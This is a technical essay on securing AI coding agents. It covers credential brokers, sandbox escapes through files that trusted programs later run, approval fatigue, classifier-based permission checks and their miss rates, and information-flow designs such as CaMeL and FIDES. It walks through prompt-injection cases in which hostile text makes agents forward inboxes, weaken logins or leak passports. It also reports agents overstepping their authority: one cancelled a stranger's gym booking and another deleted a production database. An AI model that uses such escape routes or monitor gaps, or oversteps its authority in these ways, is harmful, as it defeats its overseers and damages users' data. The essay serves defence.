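A short-lived scoped token limits what an agent can do and for how long. The developer might issue one that can read a single repository and write to a single branch (a separate line of changes) for an hour. A hijacked agent could still send the token to an attacker, who could read the code or overwrite the branch until the token expired. Other repositories would be safe, as long as the code server checked the token's limits properly. According to GitLab, the package service in OpenAI's July incident failed to check its tokens.

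A broker keeps the key out of the sandbox. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, the broker runs in a neighbouring container. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. The broker also limits the rate, destinations and size of the agent's requests. The designers had audited their own agents and found keys in start-up files, project settings and configuration files that any user on the machine could read.

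*Tracekit Box* gives the agent a placeholder instead of the secret. A proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the secret, but only in one part of a request and only for exact destinations. If the placeholder or the secret appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks that traffic. It also removes the secret from replies, because a service that repeated the request back would otherwise reveal the secret to the agent. When several agents share a machine, one might try to use another's broker. *Aegis OS* (2026), an operating environment for coding agents, addresses this on Linux by requiring each sandbox to present its own random token to the proxy.

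With a broker, a hijacked login agent could not steal the key, but it could still read the code or overwrite the branch by sending requests through the broker for as long as the operator left both running. At PocketOS, a broker would have attached the access token to the request that deleted the database volume, unless its rules refused deletions. Because a broker does little to prevent misuse, it makes sense to have it hold a short-lived, scoped token rather than a powerful permanent key.

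A broker in a neighbouring container may share a kernel with the agent, so a kernel flaw could expose every key the broker holds. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the broker, the network rules and the logs in a second virtual machine, and uses processor features to protect that machine's memory from both the agent's virtual machine and the host. The agent's machine can reach the outside only through the second machine. An agent that took over its own kernel would still face the same network rules, and if it found another route to the network, it would not have the user's credentials.

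Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype of Airlock on a small development board. Its network throughput was 51–70% lower than with everything in one virtual machine, though they expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. They exclude misuse of authorised remote services from Airlock's guarantees, so stronger hardware isolation doesn't remove the broker's main limitation.

### Files that trusted programs run later

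The login agent's job is to change the repository, so the sandbox has to let its changes reach code editors, version-control tools and build servers, which may run some of those changes.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to get past the restrictions of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. In one case, the agent changed the copy of the Python interpreter in a project folder, and Cursor's Python extension, which was not sandboxed, ran that copy while looking for available interpreters. In another, the agent wrote a task definition that Antigravity later ran outside the sandbox.

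Despite the series' title, cases like these are not strictly escapes, since no boundary covered the program that used the files.

Cohen and colleagues trace the seven cases to four kinds of mistake:

- A sandbox that allows everything except a list of dangerous operations will miss some, because operating systems have so many features.
- Project settings often contain commands, although developers tend to think of them as data.
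- A command that sounds harmless, such as one for displaying a past change, may have options that write files or start other programs.
- A privileged background service, such as the one that manages Docker containers, may do things for the agent that the sandbox forbids the agent to do itself. This is effective reach on a single machine, with no network involved.

The researchers list five of the seven problems as fixed. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but downgraded them because it judged them difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors for this kind of handoff between agents and trusted programs. The fixes are better evidence than the firm's own assessment because the toolmakers had no reason to promote Pillar.

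*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested several defences against 74 attacks by a compromised coding agent, all of which succeeded without a defence. A sandbox around the agent's commands blocked 18. Eight of the attacks planted files for later use, and all eight succeeded once the developer ran the files outside the sandbox. The researchers chose the attacks, so 18 out of 74 does not estimate the share a sandbox would block in practice. The planted-file result is more general, because a sandbox has no effect on files run outside it.

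The paper's own system includes a broker that handles the agent's requests to read and write files and asks a person about risky ones, such as writes to editor tasks. On its own, the broker stopped every attack that went through it or referred it to a person, except for two that sent data out. It stopped none of the ten attacks that bypassed it, so it did not provide the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder called for in 1975.

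Software packages create the same problem less directly. The login fix might add a new library to the project's list of dependencies. The build server would then download that library and run its code outside the sandbox, possibly with permission to release the application.

One precaution is to stop files from leaving the sandbox automatically. The sandbox in *Steerability via constraints* lets the agent copy the repository from a read-only view but not write back to it. *Tracekit Box* controls which changes may leave, file by file. Both approaches require inspecting the changes, and the inspection can go wrong if it happens in the wrong place.

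*Avalon-M1* (2026), a project that trains agents by reinforcement learning, gives its agents full administrative control inside the sandbox. An agent could replace the inspection tools with versions that hide its changes, so the project trusts nothing inside the sandbox. But building and grading the agents' code on the project's own server would put that code on a machine that has network access and holds the reference answers. For the login fix, the company could avoid both problems by running the tests in a fresh sandbox without credentials and having a person read the changes before the build server uses them.

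### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, combines these measures with the isolation methods described earlier. It calls three controls mandatory and six recommended.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known-good destinations | Required | Stops attackers from controlling the machine remotely or sending data out |
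| Block writing outside the project folder | Required | Protects files that run automatically, and settings that an attacker could change to redirect data |
| Block writing to configuration files anywhere | Required | Hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and instruction files can steer the agent for a long time |
| Block reading outside the project folder | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the machine and find secrets |
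| Sandbox the whole development environment, under its own user account if possible | Recommended | Covers hooks, start-up scripts and other programs that a sandbox for tool calls would miss |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Limits the damage from kernel flaws |
| Ask the user each time an action would break the sandbox's limits | Recommended | Stops one approval from covering later, harmful actions |
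| Supply secrets by injection | Recommended | Keeps them from being shared with the agent |
| Clear out or replace sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Stops code, secrets and intellectual property from accumulating |

NVIDIA warns that users who see too many approval prompts start to approve risky actions without reading the prompts. It suggests tight allowlists to reduce the number of prompts, plus a company-wide list of forbidden destinations, like the one for sensitive files.

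For an agent that needs a powerful credential, a broker that keeps the credential outside the sandbox seems as important as any of the required controls. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is only recommended, presumably because a secret does less harm if the agent can't send it anywhere. But an allowlist that includes a code-hosting site or a package service may still give the agent several ways to send it out.

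The rule about configuration files is sound but hard to apply completely. The Python interpreter in the Cursor case was a program, not a configuration file, so a list of protected settings could easily have missed it. Sandboxing the whole development environment would have handled that case better, because the extension that ran the altered interpreter would also have been inside the sandbox.

### A scheme for scoring sandboxes

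Products described as sandboxes differ so much in these controls that a buyer can learn very little from the word alone. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* recommends comparing them with a scheme that georgebuilds first published as version 1.0, pending review by other developers. The article's author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells developer environments and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), has a feature called Agent Boundaries. He therefore has a commercial interest in arguing that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the OpenAI incident.

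The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means the agent can ignore the control, as with proxy settings in environment variables. At 2, separate software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it. At 3, the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session. At 4, what needs protecting doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust the control, and a set of tags shows which systems it runs on.

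Under the scheme, a sandbox counts as protecting against data theft only if it scores at least 2 for strength on each of files, network and credentials. E2B, a cloud sandbox built on Firecracker, scores 4 for files and 2 for network, but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets in environment variables. It therefore fails, despite scoring 4 for isolation. georgebuilds suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. Adding Warden, a policy tool, to E2B raises the credentials score to 2, so the combination passes.

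Taking the higher score assumes that the two products work as well together as separately. Warden can protect a secret only if E2B's agent has no other way to get it. TechRadar also points out that nearly all the published scores come from product documentation, not hands-on tests.

Some of the scores are questionable too. The scheme's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives short-lived tokens a 4, the same as a broker outside the sandbox. But an agent that receives such a token can copy it, so the token doesn't meet the guide's definition of a 4. The network score measures how hard the filter is to bypass and how detailed its rules are, but not where the allowed services can connect. The login agent's sandbox would get the same score whether its package proxy could contact one registry or the entire internet.

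TechRadar identifies two more omissions. The scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials. It also scores the quality of the logs but not how quickly a warning reaches somebody who can act on it.

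## Checking each action before it happens

The login agent's allowlist includes the company's code server because the agent has to publish its fix there. The same network address also accepts requests to delete branches, overwrite other people's work and change who can read the code. A sandbox controls whether the agent can reach the server, but not what the agent can do there.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, illustrates the difference with a case from Australia. A consumer agent running on Claude was booking a gym class when it found that the booking system didn't check who owned a reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's. The agent had legitimate access to the function that cancels reservations, so no isolation boundary would have stopped it.

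CoSAI proposes binding authority to a principal, an action, a resource and a condition. The principal is the person or program the agent acts for. At the gym, a member (principal) may cancel (action) a reservation (resource) only if it is in that member's name (condition). CoSAI adds that authority must never grow when one agent passes work to another.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining what it is allowed to do there. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. It might read financial records and propose corrections, but it should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment, even if it concludes that doing so would resolve a discrepancy.

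The gym's server was the best place for the missing check, since it had a record of who held each booking. But an agent's owner can't rely on every outside service to check properly, so the harness needs rules too.

### A policy for the login agent

Suppose the developer is called Dana. A policy for her agent might look like this, where "push" means uploading changes to the code server:

```
principal: the login agent, working for Dana
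refuse everything, except:

allow read file      if it is in the web-app repository
allow edit file      if it is in the web-app repository
                     and it is not a configuration file
allow run tests      if they run inside the sandbox
allow push           if repository = web-app
                     and branch = fix-login
                     and overwrite_history = no
                     and the task began less than 1 hour ago
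ask Dana to approve
      add library    if it comes from the package proxy
```

Twenty minutes into the task, the agent asks to push its fix to the branch fix-login. The harness finds the rule for pushing, confirms all four conditions and uploads the change.

The agent then tries to push the same change to the main branch, which feeds the live application. The push fails the branch condition and no other rule covers pushing, so the harness blocks it and returns the reason to the model, which can try something else.

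Later, a hostile comment in the bug report persuades the agent to make the login module accept any password. When the agent pushes that change to fix-login, the harness uploads it because the repository, branch, history and time all satisfy the rule. The policy restricts where a change goes but not what it does. It still limits the damage, because somebody has to merge the branch before the change reaches customers.

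Similar gaps appear in tests. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into fixed rules. Its evaluation uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads while it handles banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. With the rules in force, no attacks on the banking tasks succeeded by AgentDojo's count, but some injected payments to already known payees still went through. On a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address named in the user's request, and the written policy did not forbid this.

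### Fixed rules

Somebody has to write the rules, and an agent's needs change as it works. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts the rules and a conventional program controls how they change. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the language model proposes rules for both. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether the new policy would permit anything the old one didn't. Here it would, so the change needs approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only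 removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically. One of the emails then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, and even if the injected text causes the model to propose one, the solver flags the proposal as an expansion.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent remained about as useful. This test approved every policy expansion automatically, which switches off Progent's main guarantee, so the low rate reflects how well the model drafted the rules more than it reflects the solver. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person approving them would have had few decisions to make. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

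Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve the wrong expansion or give an ambiguous task. Rules can also be incomplete. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes four of its system's failures, 22% of the total, to a combination missing from the policy. In a comparison by its own developers, that system performed within two percentage points of Progent, its rival.

The usual score, attack success rate, can hide such gaps because, as *Ajar* (2026) points out, it records only whether the attacker's chosen call went through. A version of Dana's policy that allowed pushes to any branch could score as well as the stricter one if the test's attacks never tried another branch. *Ajar* instead measures how much authority each defence leaves open around the call that a task needs.

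### Human approval

A person can judge actions that a rule writer didn't foresee, but only if they read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

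Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them.

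The exact figure of 13.6% may not hold elsewhere, because the testers were working in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, and because Anthropic was preparing to replace manual approval with its own product. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Dana might therefore do more good by reviewing the plan and the finished change than by approving forty shell commands in between.

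### A second model that checks commands

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to another model, a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead unchecked, as do narrow actions the user has already permitted. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

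The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent can't argue for a bad command and hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspected injections.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more harmful actions through. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

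In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with deliberately ambiguous requests about jobs such as deleting branches and restarting services. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the 128 scenarios produced 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, and it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones that did.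 Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled the actions, with some human checking. The scenarios concentrate on the hardest requests, so 81.0% is not an estimate for ordinary work, but it shows how much the published 17% depends on the sample.

*Ajar* found a related limit. Auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. This happened because auto mode treats the user's words as authorisation. If Dana pasted a stranger's bug report into her request, the classifier might give the stranger's instructions the same weight as hers.

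A command can also do more than its text shows. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool, which also overwrites a source file with a comment. In another case, a requested database update also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed both. The paper's system first runs each command in a sandbox and gives its checker a short report of what changed. The checker blocked both commands, and the agent found safe ways to finish. The sandbox added about half a second per allowed command, and the whole approval took a median of 3.2 seconds.

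In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses its classifier, the default for new sessions on several paid plans, citing the study in which testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them. Testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer would have helped very little.

The evidence on prompt injection is less clear. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

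| Decider and test | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's rules, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 1.0% of attacks succeeded | No separate figure | 6% of policy updates need approval |
| Paid testers, one dangerous command each | 86.4% | No figure | A prompt for each action that needs permission |
| Auto mode, on the same commands | 11.0% | No figure | Few; repeated blocks bring in a person |
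| Auto mode, on Anthropic's real cases | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | As above |
| Auto mode, on ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% | As above |

Only the testers and auto mode faced the same commands, so the table doesn't show how fixed rules compare with either. Auto mode hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which can stall unattended work. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a scheduled run that reaches this limit waits until somebody opens it and answers.

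For the login agent, it makes sense to use fixed rules for anything Dana can state exactly, such as the branch and the package source. A classifier can check the shell commands that a short list can't cover. Dana's own review is best kept for new libraries and the final merge. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The Agents Rule of Two

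Approving actions one by one is a lot of work, so Meta proposes limiting which abilities an agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

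Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The attack needs all three properties, so the owner can block it by removing any one of them. The owner can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, B by running it on an account with no private data, or C by requiring approval before it writes to anyone new. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

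The login agent has all three properties if it reads public bug reports, works on private code and pushes changes. Under the rule, Dana would have to approve its pushes or restrict it to reports from colleagues. The second option requires the system to track where each piece of text came from.

The rule is useful against data theft, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do other kinds of damage. The agent at PocketOS had access to a sensitive system (B) and could change it (C). It deleted the production database, although nothing in the published accounts suggests that hostile text was involved. Meta describes a hypothetical internal coding agent with the same two properties, and would protect it by filtering out untrusted data. That filter would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but a rule against deleting storage volumes would have.

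Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning blindly. But according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the accompanying diagram labeled every overlap between two properties "Safe".

### AgentSandbox on AgentDojo

AgentSandbox checks actions and assigns each task to a short-lived agent that has only the data it needs. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 2025 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-4o. The attack planted an "important message" telling the agent to do something harmful before its real task.

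The researchers compared AgentSandbox with an undefended agent and four simpler defences. A tool filter removes the tools a task doesn't seem to need. An injection detector stops the agent when it suspects an attack. Delimiting puts markers around the user's request and tells the agent to follow only that request. Prompt repetition restates the request after every tool call. The figures below are averages across the four groups of tasks.

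| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.35% | 83.81% | 58.84% |
| Tool filter | 8.90% | 71.24% | 60.10% |
| Injection detector | 6.79% | 36.58% | 18.50% |
| Delimiting | 27.97% | 75.75% | 66.46% |
| Prompt repetition | 27.33% | 85.75% | 68.33% |
| AgentSandbox | 4.34% | 82.00% | 65.04% |

AgentSandbox had the lowest average attack rate and kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness. The paper's text exaggerates the improvement by giving the undefended attack rate as 58.84%, which is the share of tasks completed under attack. It also says AgentSandbox had the lowest attack rate in every group, but the detector stopped every attack on the banking and travel tasks, although it greatly reduced the amount of work completed.

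The size of the benefit depends on the model and the attack. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted the same kind of attack in all 20 banking cases without any defence. They attempted seven calls that the attacker wanted, but an outside policy check blocked them. Other models remain vulnerable. In *NOMOS*, attacks on undefended Gemma and Llama agents succeeded in 46.5% and 44.1% of banking cases. AgentSandbox's 2025 figures are therefore good evidence that dividing information can help a susceptible model, but a poor guide to how much it would help the most resistant models of 2026.

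### Unsafe replies, evidence of harm and actual damage

An attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures three outcomes separately, using 600 artificial attack cases, five models and four sets of safety instructions.

A model first receives an attack and a description of its tools, and another model judges whether the reply accepts the attacker's goal. Each unsafe reply is then examined for evidence of harm, such as a protected secret, a commitment to an unsafe action or an attempt to plant something in the agent's memory. In a separate run, the model gets working tools in a sandbox, and a program checks for harmful changes to files, emails, databases or other stored data.

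Without added safety instructions, the models gave unsafe replies in 840 of 3,000 cases. Of those replies, 504 showed evidence of harm and the other 336 were unsafe only in their text. The sandbox runs produced actual damage in 124 of 3,000 cases. Counting every unsafe reply as a successful attack would greatly overstate the damage.

Checking only the replies would also miss most of the damage. Across all four sets of instructions, Tian and colleagues matched 12,000 replies with sandbox runs of the same cases. They found damage in 347 runs, and in 291 of those the matching reply had passed the text check. A safe answer about a task is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do when it has tools. The results don't show a model giving a safe answer and then acting against it, because the replies and sandbox runs came from separate calls to the model, with different prompts and tools.

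How well a defence appears to work also depends on what is measured. One layered set of safety instructions reduced unsafe replies by about two-thirds, from 28.0% to 9.1%, but reduced cases of sandbox damage by only about two-fifths, from 124 to 76. The instructions were all in the prompt, and no outside program enforced them.

AgentDojo's standard score can mislead in a similar way. Under the *NOMOS* rules, it counted 10.5% of attacks on the Llama agent's Slack tasks as successful, although no malicious call that could change anything had run. It also left out the injected payments to known payees, which had gone through.

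## Keeping untrusted text away from the component that decides

An agent's model has usually read the attacker's text before a rule, a person or a classifier checks the action it proposes. The check then has to catch a harmful action that the text may have shaped. Designers can avoid this by splitting the agent into components so that the model that chooses actions never reads the attacker's text.

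A split is needed because the loop puts Dana's request and a stranger's bug report in the same prompt, where only the model's training keeps them apart. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a customer types a command into a form and a badly written program runs it. Programmers dealt with that by sending commands and data to the database separately. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to do the same inside a language model.

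Training a model to rank instructions makes known attacks succeed less often. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites a study in which attackers beat a combination of two such training methods every time, and twelve other defences almost as easily. Willison says that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

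### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

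Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model directs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. When the privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then directs the controller to display VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email could distort the summary, but the quarantined model has no tools to misuse, and the privileged model never receives the summary's text.

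Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list. The controller can then confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it on. For the login bug, the quarantined model could read the public report and choose between "rejects correct passwords", "accepts wrong passwords" and "page does not load".

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats its protection. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, including anything a stranger has persuaded the user to paste.

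### CaMeL and its labels

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) described another weakness. The privileged model can choose the right action and still receive the wrong data for it. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, so an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different address.

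Their system, CaMeL, replaces the controller with an interpreter that records where every piece of data came from. The privileged model, now a planner, sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the entire plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program, calling tools and the quarantined model. The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). Before every tool call, it runs a policy, a small Python function that allows or refuses the call based on the arguments and their labels.

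This is information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin and permitted readers and refusing actions that would break those labels. Computer scientists worked out the theory in the 1970s. If the system computes z from x and y, then

trusted(z) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A result is therefore untrusted if any input is, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result.

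Suppose Dana makes the request about Bob's document. The planner might write this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = quarantined("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

Dana and Bob can both read the notes, but so many people can edit them that the system marks them as untrusted. The document is a project budget that Dana, Bob and their colleague Erin may read.

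| Value | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | No | Dana, Bob |
| address, taken from notes | No | Dana, Bob |
| name, taken from notes | No | Dana, Bob |
| the budget, as stored | Yes | Dana, Bob, Erin |
| document, fetched using name | No | {Dana, Bob, Erin} ∩ {Dana, Bob} = {Dana, Bob} |

The email policy requires every recipient to be permitted to read the email's contents. Bob is permitted to read the budget, so the system sends it to him.

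Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that gives a false address for Bob and tells the assistant to delete the notes after sending the email. The deletion cannot happen, because the planner never reads the line and the plan contains no call that deletes anything. However, the quarantined model returns the false address as Bob's, and the interpreter reaches the last step with the attacker as the recipient. The attacker is not among the document's readers, so the interpreter stops and can prompt Dana for a decision. The original dual-LLM pattern would have sent the budget to the attacker.

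The attacker could instead change which document is named in the notes. If the attacker writes that Bob wanted the salary list, which only Dana and the payroll manager may read, the intersection contains only Dana, and the interpreter won't send the list to Bob. But if the attacker names last year's budget, which Bob may also read, every check passes and Bob gets the wrong document.

A stricter policy could require the recipient's address itself to be trusted, as in Willison's account of CaMeL. That would block the false address too, but it would also block Bob's real one, since both come from the notes. Dana would have to approve the email every time unless Bob was already on a list of known contacts.

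Labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

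### Letting the planner look

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before seeing any data, which is awkward when the next step depends on what the data contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. FIDES hides a piece of data in a variable only if the data's label is more restrictive than that of what the planner has already read. For example, the planner might see the dates and amounts of bank transactions but not the descriptions, which strangers can write.

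FIDES also lets the planner open a variable and read it. From then on, the planner's entire prompt counts as untrusted, and the policies block most actions that matter. This keeps the system secure but may leave the task unfinished.

The planner can sometimes avoid this by asking the quarantined model a question with a limited answer. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label, because a paragraph can contain a new attack, while a yes or no carries only one bit of information. A policy can then let the planner act on an untrusted yes but not on an untrusted paragraph. For example, the planner can ask whether an email requests a meeting and allow only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the details into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar. An attacker could cause a false appointment, but couldn't get the planner to forward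 the inbox.

Some tasks require the planner to follow untrusted text, such as a to-do list that arrives by email. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, let the planner ask the user to endorse the list, which relabels it as trusted. For a list of ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of approving ten actions. That decision matters a lot, because any instruction the user overlooks in the list also becomes trusted.

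### Six design patterns

Both systems are meant to be general-purpose assistants. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current models, and recommend building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

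| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Select the wrong action, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice | Get its own document misclassified |
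| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the data, and the planner handles it only by name | Distort the values behind the names |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Distort the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

An agent's plan can fix its actions without fixing their content. For example, an assistant asked to send today's calendar to the boss, John Doe, plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email him. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a third call, but it can change what the email says.

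Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine ten applications, and they match only one of the six patterns, the dual LLM, to a software-engineering agent. The others fit Dana's agent badly because it can't list its edits before it has read the code, and a yes or no about each file wouldn't tell it how to fix the bug. A quarantined model could still read the public bug report, as long as it passes the planner only a choice from a fixed list and perhaps an error code. The planner could then read the company's own repository directly, if the company is willing to trust everything in it.

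### What the separation guarantees

The basic guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the agent's execution within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new one. This holds even if the quarantined model follows every instruction it reads, because the guarantee depends on the interpreter, not on the model's judgement. It assumes that the user, the planner, the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy.

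Costa and colleagues prove that policies in FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that rules out forbidden direct flows of information, such as copying a secret into an email to somebody who may not read it. Explicit secrecy doesn't rule out indirect flows. If a plan emails Bob only when a confidential budget exceeds a million dollars, Bob learns something about the budget from getting the email, whatever it contains. The proof also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages, so Lampson's covert channels remain open. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property, but it would have prevented the agent from using almost any tool with a visible effect once it had read a secret.

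Neither guarantee ensures that the content of a permitted action is correct. Bob can still get the wrong budget, and an attacker can still cause a summary to omit information. Kolluri and colleagues say their system does not prevent hallucinations or misunderstood tasks, so ordinary errors also get through, probably including the deletion at PocketOS.

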